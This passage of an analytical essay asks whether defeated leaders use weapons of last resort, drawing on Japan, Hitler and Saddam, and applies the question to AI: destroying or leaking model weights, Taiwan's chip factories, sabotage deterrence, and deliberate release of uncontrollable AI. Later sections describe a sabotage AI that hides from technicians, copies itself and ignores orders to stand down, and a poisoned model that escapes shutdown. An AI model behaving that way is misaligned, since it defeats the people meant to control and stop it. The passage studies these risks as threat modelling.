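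The evidence for the remark is thin, however. The remark appears in *The Devil's Doctors*, a popular history by Mark Felton. Cox, who directs the US Navy's history office, gives a more mundane reason, that the Japanese navy did not yet have five submarines of the right kind. Cox also relied on other people's books. No participant discussed the plan publicly until 1977, when Eno Yoshio, a former navy captain, gave a newspaper interview. Ishio Kobata, one of the men chosen for the mission, remembered it as an attack on an enemy base, according to We Are The Mighty, a popular military website. The United States also gave Ishii immunity in exchange for his data, and Johnson (2021), in *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731's Human Experimentation*, blames an American cover-up for the slow emergence of details about the unit's experiments. Much of the story therefore rests on what people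 were willing to recall decades later.

The accounts also disagree about whether Umezu changed his mind. According to The National Interest's *Japan Might Have Invented the Ultimate Way to Kill an Aircraft Carrier*, some sources have him cancelling the attack in March, while in others the end of the war prevented it. Cox thinks he became interested again in August. We Are The Mighty reports that he approved the plan that month because the submarines were on schedule. In fact they were not on schedule, since only two of the aircraft-carrying submarines ever entered service and shipbuilders had stopped work on a third in June. But the army believed that more were coming, so Umezu may have been misinformed. If he did return to the plan, his objection in March was probably more practical than moral.

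Cox describes the attack as retaliation for the American firebombing of Japanese cities. Retaliation may have become a motive, but the navy proposed the plan about three months before the great fire raid on Tokyo. Eno recalled that Japan was losing badly and that "any means to win would have been all right", which sounds more like a gamble for resurrection. The Japanese military had also used plague before it was desperate, when its aircraft dropped infested fleas on the Chinese city of Ningbo in 1940.

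The navy's other decisions suggest that its planners still cared about affecting the war. After Okinawa fell in June 1945, they dropped a plan to bomb the Panama Canal because it could no longer make a difference. They sent the two finished submarines to attack American aircraft carriers in the western Pacific instead.

Umezu wanted to fight to the last, so he probably did not consider the war over. Retaliation could still hurt Japan badly, although so many of its cities had already burned that he might have discounted that threat. He could block the attack because subordinates had proposed it. There is no sign that Emperor Hirohito ordered it, so the case does not show whether a Japanese general would have refused a direct order.

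After the surrender, Ishii, the scientist who had developed the germ weapons, made another plan to use them, this time in suicide attacks on the American occupation troops. This is nearer to vindictive destruction, because Japan had already lost and an attack could hardly have reversed the defeat. General Umezu and his deputy, General Torashirō Kawabe, stopped him. They reportedly did not want him to die, and told him to wait calmly for the next opportunity.

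### Germany's unused nerve agents

German chemists discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin, and Germany had made about 12,000 tons of nerve agent by the end of the war. The Allies did not know about these agents, and Hitler did not use them. Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017) quotes an American army textbook's judgment that German attacks with them might have changed the war's outcome. It also quotes the weapons expert Raymond Zilinskas, who called Hitler's restraint "a real mystery".

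Otto Ambros, a chemist and director of the chemical company IG Farben, told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal about one of Hitler's discussions of chemical weapons. On 15 May 1943 Ambros flew to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia and reported that stocks of most types of gas were less than half of what the General Staff wanted. Hitler was disappointed and asked what the other side was doing. Ambros replied that countries with more raw materials could probably make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler said Germany at least had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros told him this was probably wrong, because chemists had published on tabun as early as 1902 and somebody had patented sarin. He warned that if Germany used these agents, its enemies would soon make them in much larger quantities.

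Ambros was mistaken about what the Allies knew, but a false belief about retaliation can deter a leader as well as a true one. He was also a defendant answering friendly questions, with strong reason to claim credit for talking Hitler out of gas warfare. He told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that Goebbels, Bormann and Robert Ley, the head of the Nazi labor organization, had advocated using gas, but admitted that he had never spoken to any of them. By his account, they pressed for it again in August 1944, and he and Speer opposed them.

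Ambros testified that Hitler did not want to use gas, and Bangor Daily News (2017) reports that he refused when officers pleaded with him to use sarin. The newspaper mentions speculation that he refused because he had been a victim of mustard gas in 1918. This explanation is hard to assess, because memories of being gassed could have put him off using gas on soldiers but did not stop him from having more than a million people gassed in the camps. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Military Conflict* calls the historians' answers speculative.

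Another explanation is that gas offered no lasting advantage. HistoryNet argues that any advanced country could make it, so the Allies would have retaliated at once, and that Germany was no better protected than they were. This argument explains the restraint with mustard gas better than with nerve agents, which the Allies did not have. A shortage of aircraft may have mattered in 1945, when Germany could do little bombing. But it does not explain why Hitler held back in 1943, and the army could have fired gas from artillery.

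Fear of retaliation best explains why Hitler did not use gas in 1943 and 1944, when he still had an army and cities to protect. It is less convincing for March 1945. If he no longer cared how Germans would live after a defeat, the prospect of Allied gas attacks on German cities should hardly have restrained him, and if he wanted to punish the Germans, he might have welcomed such attacks. But Allied gas would also have hit the troops he was counting on to close the gaps in the front. The fact that he still did not use gas is therefore weak evidence that he meant that month's demolition order as denial. It is also possible that he could not deliver enough gas, or that nobody raised the subject again.

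Even Hitler is not a clear example of a leader who knew he had lost, because he was still talking about a last-second reversal at the end of March. Speer and others obstructed the demolitions, and subordinates might also have blocked an order to use gas, but Hitler is not known to have given one.

### Saddam's orders in 1991

Iraq had used chemical weapons for years before the Gulf War, so Saddam Hussein had no moral objection to them. *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* (Buch and Sagan, 2013) quotes a recording of a meeting in mid-January 1991, around the time the American-led coalition began bombing. Saddam wanted the chemical and germ weapons ready for use against Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities", but said he would use them only if there was a great necessity. Hussein Kamel, his son-in-law and weapons chief, told him that month that the weapons were ready (The Washington Institute,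 2010). In 1995 Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the war (United Nations, *Note by the Secretary-General*, 1995).

The US Department of Defense's *Scuds and Chemical and Biological Weapons* quotes the CIA's view that Saddam Hussein's forces were "virtually certain" to use chemical weapons if a coalition offensive pushed them back. The ground war began on 24 February 1991 and drove them out of Kuwait in four days, but the expected chemical attacks never came.

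The usual explanation for why Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War is American deterrence. That January, Secretary of State James Baker had warned the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that Americans would demand vengeance for such an attack and would remove the Iraqi government. Buch and Sagan doubt that deterrence made much difference. Aziz refused to pass on a letter from President Bush with a similar warning, and Saddam set fire to Kuwait's oil wells although the letter had warned against that too.

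David Palkki, who worked with the captured Iraqi records, said at The Washington Institute that fear of nuclear retaliation, fear of losing power and technical difficulties together did not fully explain Saddam's restraint. Saddam thought that the United States might use nuclear weapons whatever he did, and that it had wanted to overthrow him since the late 1970s. These beliefs weaken the case that deterrence restrained him but do not refute it, because he may still have wanted to avoid making an attack more likely.

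After his capture, Saddam told his interrogators that he had kept the weapons to defend Iraq's sovereignty, which the war had not threatened, and that people would have called him stupid for using them in any other situation. He might have tidied up his reasons in hindsight, but this account fits what he said in January 1991. The coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, and he stayed in power. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) includes a recording from around March 1991 in which he discusses how Iraq won the war. He had lost Kuwait, but he did not think of himself as defeated, and retaliation for using the weapons could have taken away everything he had left.

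Accounts conflict on who besides Saddam could have ordered an attack. Iraqi officials told United Nations inspectors that commanders had authority to launch chemical and biological warheads if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad. The inspectors replied that this did not rule out other uses, and documents suggested that Iraq had also prepared for surprise attacks. In the January recording, Saddam tells his advisers that if they no longer hear his voice, they will hear somebody else's, and can take the order to attack from him. A successor would therefore still have had to give the order, and could presumably have decided not to.

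*Iraq's Use of CW in Gulf War* (1997) cites a wartime report in the London *Sunday Times* that Saddam had let front-line commanders use chemical weapons at their discretion once the ground offensive began. But captured senior officers all denied that their divisions had received any, according to FAS's *Gulf War Non-Use of Chemical Weapons*, and the coalition found none in the stockpiles it captured. Prisoners had good reason to deny having them, but the captured stockpiles support their account. If Saddam did give commanders this permission, their troops probably had no chemical weapons to use.

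Saddam's plan for strikes on Israeli and Saudi cities after his death is more interesting than his restraint. Such a plan can deter an attack if the enemy knows about it. Otherwise it works mainly as revenge, unless the surviving government could still use the strikes to save itself. Saddam had boasted publicly about his chemical weapons, but he seems to have discussed this plan only with his own officials. That suggests he wanted the strikes carried out even if he was no longer there to benefit.

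### Regimes that did use chemical weapons

Within days of the ceasefire, Saddam's government used sarin on its own people. Shiite rebels had taken Karbala, and much of the country was in revolt. According to the Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iraq Used Sarin in 1991*, Hussein Kamel ordered chemical weapons prepared, and on 7 March technicians readied sarin bombs for helicopters to drop on rebels near the city. Accounts of the number dropped range from 10 to 32, and the number of people killed is unknown.

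The regime used the weapons to survive, because the revolt threatened it more immediately than the coalition had. The rebels could not retaliate in kind, but the coalition could, and its troops were still in Iraq. The Iraqis decided against mustard gas because it was too easy to detect, which suggests they still feared being caught. When the sarin seemed to have failed, they switched to tear gas, so they apparently wanted to stop the rebellion by whatever means worked.

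The details come from the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion. The group judged that the sarin bombs had probably not worked properly, but that chemical weapons had helped crush the revolt. Iraq had also used chemical weapons to avoid defeat in its 1980s war with Iran, turning back mass infantry attacks when everything else had failed.

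Two other cases also suggest that losing governments will use chemical weapons when they think it might help and expect little additional punishment. In 2013, during a civil war that threatened its survival, the Syrian government attacked Ghouta, near Damascus, with sarin. Its victims had no chemical weapons. Germany was still firing gas shells as its army retreated in the fall of 1918. By then both sides had been using gas for years, so Germany had no new retaliation to fear. Neither is a clear case of revenge after all hope had gone.

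### The base rate of last-act use

If Japan, Germany and Iraq count as three chances for a vengeful last attack, the rate is zero out of three, but three cases are weak evidence that the true rate is low. If each losing leader independently had a 63 percent chance of using such weapons, all three would still hold back about 5 percent of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, the three cases therefore rule out only rates above about 63 percent.

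Of these three cases, only Hitler's involved a leader who was about to lose everything while he still had the weapons. Saddam thought he had won in 1991, and Japan's leaders surrendered while they still had a country and an emperor to preserve. We can learn almost nothing from one case about how often leaders in that position use such weapons. Terrill, in a study for the US Army, adds the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, in which Israel may have considered using nuclear weapons and Egypt biological ones. But neither government was close to destruction when that war ended, so it is no better as a test.

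Iraq in 2003 would have been the best test, because Saddam did lose his country, but by then he had no such weapons left to use. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he had ordered Hussein Kamel in July 1991 to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons because United Nations inspections were unexpectedly thorough. The group found no evidence of a plan to use chemical weapons in 2003, although Saddam's son Uday, who commanded a militia, reportedly tried to get some. Saddam's behavior that year is therefore better evidence for removing such weapons in advance than for trusting a defeated leader not to use them.

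Deterrence makes these cases harder to apply to a leader who no longer cares about retaliation. Expected retaliation is part of c in the rule given earlier. Saddam expected heavy retaliation in 1991, and Hitler seems to have expected it in 1943.

None of these weapons could act by itself, either. Gas stays where people put it or drifts with the wind. Plague comes closer, because it can keep spreading without further human decisions, but it cannot choose targets or work around efforts to stop it. Cox doubts that it would have spread as well in American cities as it had in China. Starting the epidemic would also have taken more than 700 people, counting five submarine crews of 144 each, the pilots and Ishii's staff. A shortage of submarines alone may have been enough to stop the attack.

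## What would denial lead a defeated leader to do with AI?

If a government with advanced AI were losing a war, it might want to keep the victor from using the technology. The victor could capture chips, chip factories, data centers, the weights of trained models, and the people who know how to build more. A leader whose only motive was denial would try to delete, disable or evacuate them. Releasing an AI would be a strange way to do this, because the victor could find and copy a system running on computers all over the world.

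### Deleting, disabling and evacuating

In 1941 Stalin wanted his officials to move what they could and destroy only the rest. Model weights are unusually easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send abroad in about 27 minutes. The government could then delete the copy left behind, or encrypt it and take away the key, much as German engineers removed essential parts from factories and hid them. The victor could not use the encrypted file, but the owners could restore the model if they came back.

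Deleting an AI's weights keeps them from the victor only if every copy is deleted. In March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months later Amazon announced it could not restore data "hosted exclusively" in one of its three Emirati zones. But companies can usually reach their data from another site when one goes down, as *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Egypt Independent, 2026) explains. A leader who blew up a data center would therefore deny the victor the chips in it, but perhaps not the weights, which spies might also have copied long before.

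The data centers themselves are much easier to deny to an enemy. An insurer quoted by Egypt Independent describes them as giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, which their owners can do little to protect from bombs. By August 2026 Iran and the United States had attacked at least five in the Gulf region. These attacks were not scorched earth, since neither side was destroying territory it held. Iran had mixed motives. It was trying to cause economic pain, and *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the Emirates revised their plans for AI data centers. But Iran also said it had hit Amazon's Bahrain site again in July because the company served American military intelligence, which would be denial. A retreating government would not need drones, because it could truck the chips away or smash them.

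A government can fly its engineers out if they are willing to go and it starts early enough. A ruthless leader might imprison or kill them instead, which would also be denial.

A victor could also use captured weights sooner than a captured factory. The factory may take months to restart, but a victor with its own data centers might have the model running within days. Deleting weights can therefore make sense as denial even in the last weeks of a war, when blowing up a chip factory no longer does. Deletion matters much less if the victor already has an equally good model.

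If deleting the model keeps it from the victor, releasing it adds nothing to Δp in the rule given earlier. A leader who still preferred release would have to want something other than denial.

### The argument over Taiwan's chip factories

The longest-running debate about destroying AI hardware concerns Taiwan, which makes the vast majority of the world's advanced chips, mostly at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. They thought China could probably conquer the island even if the United States defended it, so they wanted to make conquest not worthwhile. China's own factories made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, so losing TSMC would paralyze its high-tech industries during the war and hurt its economy for years afterwards. They also suggested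 evacuating Taiwan's chip engineers and aiming missiles at chip factories on the mainland. They cited the precedent of Sweden, which threatened to wreck its iron mines during the Second World War to discourage a German invasion.

McKinney and Harris call this threat deterrence by punishment, in Snyder's sense. Carrying it out would be partly denial, because China would be short of chips while it was still fighting. But most of the harm would come later, when Taiwan had probably lost.

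This makes the threat hard to believe. Suppose that avoiding an invasion is worth 1,000 units to Taiwan, and that the threat lowers the chance of one from 10 to 8 percent. The threat is then worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units. If losing the factories would add 200 units to the damage of an invasion, the expected loss from carrying out the threat is 0.08 × 200 = 16 units, so Taiwan gains by committing itself. But once an invasion has started, destroying the factories can no longer deter it, and Taiwan would lose 200 units, minus whatever it gained by slowing the Chinese army. The Indonesian commanders in East Timor were in a similar position after the vote.

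McKinney and Harris therefore suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed. But with the numbers above, a 2 percent chance of a false alarm setting it off would cancel the whole gain, since 0.02 × 200 = 4.

Eric Chan of the US Air Force replied that losing the chip industry would be minor next to the damage that any war over Taiwan would do to China's economy. Cliff (2022), who studies the Chinese military at the US Army War College, agreed in a podcast also called *Broken Nest*. China sells more than $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan alone, and would probably lose that trade in a war. Cliff also pointed out that China already enjoys nearly all the material benefits of unification. The remaining benefits are mostly symbolic, so nobody can calculate how much China's leaders would sacrifice for them. He still thought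 the proposal had some value, because anything that adds to China's losses helps to deter an invasion.

Chan and Cliff judged the proposal as a deterrent, and it does look weak as one. Their objections matter less if the aim is denial, because a chip shortage would hamper Chinese arms production whatever China's leaders hoped to gain from the war.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* raises a different objection, that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, and recommends an embargo on selling chips to China instead. But a Chinese analyst told McKinney and Harris that the Chinese military aimed to complete an invasion within 14 hours. If the war were nearly that short, new chips would not get into missiles before it ended. McKinney and Harris also wanted both an embargo and demolition, so the two are not really alternatives.

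The factories might be stopped without explosives. *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, a 2024 Bloomberg report published by the South China Morning Post, cites anonymous sources who said ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could switch off TSMC's machines remotely. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The companies declined to comment. Evertiq's *ASML* suggests that the switch would probably be unnecessary, because the machines need many technicians to keep working, and those technicians would be unlikely to stay in Taiwan during an invasion.

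*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) extends this argument to the whole industry. TSMC's factories depend on Dutch and Japanese machines, Japanese chemicals, and design software from several countries. China would have a good reason to seize the factories if they could run on Taiwanese supplies alone, but it could not operate them without these imports.

Demolition would therefore add little to a shut-off and an embargo, just as blowing up a German factory in 1945 added little to removing a few of its parts. A shut-off is also reversible, so Taiwan would still have an industry if the invaders left or never reached it. The worry that Chinese engineers might restart the machines, given several years, is a reasonable one about China's long-term power, but it has little to do with winning the war.

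The debate was still going on in the summer of 2026. 蕃新聞's *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026) (Would the United States or the Chinese Communists Destroy TSMC in Wartime?) reviews it for Taiwanese readers. Robert O'Brien, a former American national security adviser, had said that the United States and its allies would never let TSMC's factories fall into Chinese hands, then clarified three times that only China would destroy them. Elbridge Colby, an American defense official, had repeatedly called for disabling or destroying TSMC if China invaded. Morris Chang, the company's founder, expected a war to destroy it in any case. Taiwan's economy ministry argued that power failures and missing supplies would soon stop the factories even if nobody damaged them. Meanwhile, a commentary account linked to Beijing was recommending that China guarantee TSMC's independence as a business after unification, which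 assumes that the company would survive.

TSMC is also spending about $250 billion on ten plants in the United States. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that this will draw Americans into a war, and argues that protecting the factories in Taiwan would not justify one. As more chips come from Arizona, Americans would lose less if somebody destroyed the Taiwanese factories, so demolition may become easier to support in Washington, though it would be just as disastrous for Taiwan.

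### Sabotaging a rival's AI

A government can also try to keep AI from a rival before the rival has finished building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks of increasing severity, from hacking to model poisoning (secretly corrupting a model) to destroying data centers or the supply of chips.

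Much of the criticism is about whether a government could tell when to attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* likewise doubts that rivals could see enough of each other's progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that states will be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects anyway, so it is better to turn that temptation into stable deterrence.

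Other writers have looked for ways to make attacks less likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could lower the risk of a preventive war by convincing its rivals that it would not use an overwhelming lead against them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the American government say how it would respond to the theft of model weights or an attack on its AI infrastructure, and calls the lack of such a strategy a significant gap.

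A government about to lose the AI race is in some ways like a retreating army. Its form of denial would be sabotage, aimed at stopping a powerful system from running. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, one reason a state might attack a rival's project is the fear that the rival will build an AI that does not do what its makers want. A state that released an uncontrollable AI to prevent this would create much the same danger.

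### Leaking the weights

Leaking a powerful model's weights is closer to denial than releasing an uncontrollable AI is, because a leak would end a victor's monopoly on the model. But if the victor does not have the model yet, publishing the weights would hand it over, so deleting them is the better way to deny it. Leaking makes sense as denial only when deletion has failed or come too late, and the victor has a copy or is certain to get one.

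Even if the losing government publishes the model's weights, the victor can go on using the model. The victor's army loses only its advantage over other countries that now have the model, and this helps the losing side only if one of those countries can affect the war in time. The losing government could get most of that benefit by sending the weights privately to an ally. Publishing them also arms criminals, terrorists and the country's future enemies, and nobody can take the weights back.

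A leader might leak the weights anyway, to stop the victor from dominating the world after the war. This aim is political and need not be spiteful. A leader who sincerely thought that a monopoly on advanced AI would lead to a permanent dictatorship might accept great danger to prevent it. But the leak would no longer be denial, since it would not affect the outcome of the war.

Leaking a model is different from releasing an uncontrollable AI, but it could still lead to a loss of control because so many people could run the model. Suppose that 50 groups have enough computers to run it and each has a 1 percent chance of losing control of it. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one group loses control is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. A leader could therefore cause a disaster by leaking a model, even if they correctly believed that most people would handle it responsibly.

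### Could a loose AI count as denial?

An uncontrollable AI might make a country very hard to occupy by shutting down railways, corrupting payrolls or cutting power to barracks. But this disruption helps the losing side only if somebody is still fighting and can take advantage of it, as Kutuzov's army did in 1812. If the losing side has no army, ally or resistance movement left, the occupier can spend longer on repairs.

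Even when somebody is still fighting, a leader who wants denial should prefer an AI that its operators can control. They could direct it at the occupier's supply trains and away from hospitals. They could also offer to switch it off in return for better peace terms, which they couldn't do with an uncontrollable AI. An uncontrollable AI might also damage the resistance or its allies as much as the occupier. Its Δp could easily be negative, which is what British commanders in Malaya feared about destroying the waterworks.

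The strongest military reason to choose an AI that needs no supervision is that, if its operators expect to be captured soon, it may be the only kind of system that can continue the sabotage. This would count as denial if the leader expected a resistance movement or a foreign ally to carry on the war. However, a leader who expects liberation has a reason to want the country's power stations and computers to still work afterwards. Speer made the same argument for sparing the Minette mines.

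A leader might also talk of "denying them victory". This can be an ordinary military aim while the outcome is open. Once the outcome is settled, it can only mean keeping the winners from enjoying what they have won, which is spite even if the leader still calls it denial. A leader could stretch the idea of denial as far as Hitler did in his decree, and describe almost any computer network as something the enemy might use.

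### How denial could still end in a loss of control

Denial gives a leader little reason to want an uncontrollable AI, but it could lead to the release of one by accident. The most likely way is probably a hurried leak. With enemy troops a few days away, officials might publish a model that its developers had not finished testing, or had withheld because they thought it was dangerous. The officials would have no time to remove its most harmful abilities, and the people who understood the risks might already have fled.

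Evacuation could go wrong in a similar way if it were as rushed as the Soviet evacuation of 1941. A government that sent a model's weights abroad in 27 minutes might need much longer to move the staff and equipment it used to monitor the model. An ally that started running the model before they arrived might not know how to restrain it.

A sabotage AI left behind in occupied territory is more worrying, because the qualities that would make it effective would also make it hard to control. It would have to work without instructions, hide from the occupier's technicians, and perhaps copy itself to new computers when they found it. If its operators died or lost their access, there might be nobody able to call it off when the war ended. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer left on a Philippine island, kept fighting the Second World War until 1974, when his old commander came and relieved him of duty.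 Onoda recognized the man and obeyed, but an AI trained to ignore false orders to surrender might also ignore real ones.

The designers could reduce this danger by making the system stop after a few months unless it received a signal, or by giving an ally the means to shut it down. Either precaution would make it a slightly worse weapon, since the occupier could wait out the deadline or steal the shutdown code. A leader who still cared about the home population would probably accept that, but one who gave its losses almost no weight, as Hitler apparently did in March 1945, might leave the precautions out to gain a few more weeks of sabotage.

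Model poisoning could cause an accident even if no one released an AI. A losing side might corrupt its own model before the enemy captured it, hoping that the model would fail when the victor relied on it. If the model only gave bad answers, the sabotage would be like spoiling a well. But the saboteurs could not be sure how the model would behave once the victor gave it more computers and more authority, and the victor might not discover the tampering until the model could no longer be shut down.

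## Would spite or hope lead a defeated leader to release an uncontrollable AI?

A leader who only wants to keep AI out of the victor's hands can delete the models and fly the engineers abroad. A leader who released an uncontrollable AI on purpose would need another reason. The obvious ones are spite and the hope that the AI might still save the regime. A leader might also want to carry out an earlier threat, or might rather see the world ruled by an AI than by the enemy.

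People usually study disasters caused by human decisions about AI separately from those in which an AI acts against its operators. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, for example, covers only the first kind. A deliberate release would be both, since a person would decide to release the AI but nobody would decide what it did next. Most of the relevant arguments therefore come from writing about neighboring subjects, such as fanaticism and the pressures of war.

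### Would some leaders prefer ruin?

Some people seem to prefer ruin to survival on terms they reject. If Speer reported him correctly, Hitler thought it better to destroy what the surviving Germans would need. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had tried to start a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity. The cult was not losing a war, but its plans suggest a group can want mass death without targeting a particular enemy.

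Althaus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that people like this could do far more harm with advanced AI. They describe ideological fanatics as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including extreme violence. By their count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst mass killings since 1800. They also worry about malevolent people, who have strong traits such as sadism or narcissism. Malevolent people mostly look after themselves, while many fanatics will die for their cause. Releasing an uncontrollable AI could kill the leader who ordered it, so a malevolent leader with a safe exile arranged would have a good reason not to release it, but a fanatic might not care about the risk.

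Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to find out how common the wish for extreme punishment is. They analyzed the 1,084 who passed checks for attention, honesty and consistency. They counted only respondents who agreed that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever", separately chose "forever" as the time the most evil people should spend in unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent met all three conditions, and in the other three countries 19 to 25 percent did. When the statement was instead that they would create such a system themselves if they could, the figures for the two groups of countries were 7 to 11 percent and 16 to 23 percent.

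These figures are well above the 3.3 percent of Slovak adults who paid to hurt a stranger when they could have helped instead. But those strangers had done nothing wrong, while the survey asked about people whom the respondents already regarded as evil, and agreeing with a statement is free. Many respondents were also inconsistent. In Pakistan, 51 percent agreed with the statement about hell but only about 11 percent also met the other two conditions, even after the checks had excluded 87 percent of the original sample. Althaus and colleagues warn that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable and that their online samples did not represent whole populations. Some people may have clicked through quickly and meant only that they disapprove of evil.

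Even taken at face value, these answers do not show that people would prefer the destruction of both sides to an enemy's victory, because nobody had to make that choice or give up anything they valued. For the earlier rule, Δp·V + s·h > c, the survey is evidence about s, the weight people put on an enemy's suffering, but not about c, the loss they would accept on their own side. Support for creating hell was only weakly correlated with sadism (0.25) and measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37), so many of the harshest respondents may have been fairly ordinary in other ways.

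*Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* drew a good deal of criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum. One objection was that its list of mass killings is circular, because anyone who selects intentional killings will naturally find fanatics behind them. A co-author replied that people also kill intentionally out of greed or strategic interest, and that the list includes two cases, King Leopold's Congo and the First World War, in which fanaticism was not a major cause. This is a fair answer, but the list has a different weakness as evidence about defeated leaders. It mostly covers what fanatics did while they held power, and their victims were mostly people they hated, so it tells us little about whether fanatics who have lost will destroy their own side as well.

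An Indonesian doctoral student in sociology objected that calm, confident people who think of themselves as rational can be just as dangerous as zealots. The student cited American support for the Indonesian massacres of 1965 and 1966, which killed between 500,000 and one million people. The co-author blamed fanatical anti-communism and said the American officials had betrayed liberal principles. Another reader compared this to the excuse that communist atrocities were not real communism. Whoever is right about Indonesia, the student's point applies to AI. A leader who calmly concluded that releasing an AI was the least bad option would be as dangerous as one who did it in a rage, and anyone looking for fanatics would miss the danger.

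### Why release makes poor revenge

An uncontrollable AI might destroy whatever the leader loves. Fanatics are devoted to their own side as well as hostile to the other, and most want a nation, faith or movement to outlive them. In most of the cases of vindictive destruction described earlier, such as Himmler's razing of Warsaw, the losers destroyed things that belonged to somebody else or that they were about to abandon. Nobody can abandon the whole world in the same way, although a leader who expects to die soon might feel that they can.

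A leader who released an uncontrollable AI also could not choose its victims. It might attack a neighboring country the leader hated, but it might equally attack everybody, or do most of its damage at home, where it started. It might even be fairly harmless. Althaus and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to be wise and benevolent, and a system successfully trained that way might refuse to hurt anyone, even if the leader released it to cause ruin.

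An obedient AI would be a much better instrument of revenge than an uncontrollable one, because the leader could aim it at particular people and make sure they knew who had sent it. Obedience would matter even more for the punishments in the survey, since someone who wants evil people to suffer forever needs a system that follows instructions for a very long time. Althaus and colleagues similarly think the worst futures may come from fanatics who command an obedient AI, rather than from an AI that escapes control.

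A spiteful leader might still choose to release an AI if a better weapon were unavailable. The leader might have no obedient system powerful enough to do serious harm, or, as with sabotage, the victor might be about to capture the operators. Saddam's plan for strikes after his own death had a similar appeal.

The more important exception is a leader who has also turned against the home population. The danger to that population would not deter such a leader, and might even appeal to them. Hitler may have been such a leader. A leader who hated all of humanity would not need to choose victims either, but such people rarely end up running governments, because that takes many allies.

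### Hoping that the AI will save the regime

Fanaticism can encourage hope as well as spite, so a fanatic who released an AI might sincerely be trying to win. Many fanatics hold what psychologists call sacred values, things they refuse to trade for anything else. In the rule, such a leader's V is practically infinite, so even a tiny chance of rescue justifies almost any loss. Fanatics also tend to overestimate their chances. Althaus and colleagues give the example of the Islamic State, which in 2014 had tens of thousands of fighters and a budget of perhaps $2 billion. It fought a coalition backed by the United States, which was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its military.

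Sacred values can give way, however. Althaus and colleagues describe surrender as a sacred prohibition for imperial Japan, whose government fought on after losing its navy, its air force, its supply lines and Hiroshima. But it surrendered within days of losing Nagasaki, while it still had an army and most of its territory.

A leader could imagine several ways an AI might rescue the regime. Engineers might have trained it to be loyal, so that it kept fighting for the government without supervision. The disruption it caused might hurt the enemy more than the regime, if the enemy's economy depended more heavily on computers. Or the enemy might call off the war to deal with the AI.

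None of these is very convincing. If the engineers cannot reliably direct the system, they cannot be sure of its loyalty either. A country with more computers to lose usually has more engineers to repair them. And a shared danger might bring the enemy more allies instead of leading to a truce, especially as the defeated leader could not offer to call the AI off. But for a leader facing prison or death, the gamble only has to look better than accepting defeat, as the submarine campaign did to Germany's leaders in 1917.

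If the engineers say that the AI will probably obey, a hopeful leader may think of the decision as using a new weapon, not as a release. Using it becomes a release only when the AI stops following orders and nobody can stop it. This is probably the easiest way for hope to end in disaster, because nobody has to want an uncontrollable AI or know that they have one.

Wartime conditions make that kind of mistake more likely. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether researchers have been wrong to treat civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts as a much smaller source of catastrophic risk than wars between great powers. One of their hypotheses is that such conflicts make people more likely to lose control of advanced AI.

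They suggest three ways this could happen. Shortages and time pressure could lead a government to deploy a system before it was safe. In a long war that wore down the state, officials might let AI replace people in intelligence, coordination and decision-making, which would give a system with hidden aims more information and power. The confusion of war would also make it harder to notice that an AI was slipping out of control, identify the system responsible, and intervene.

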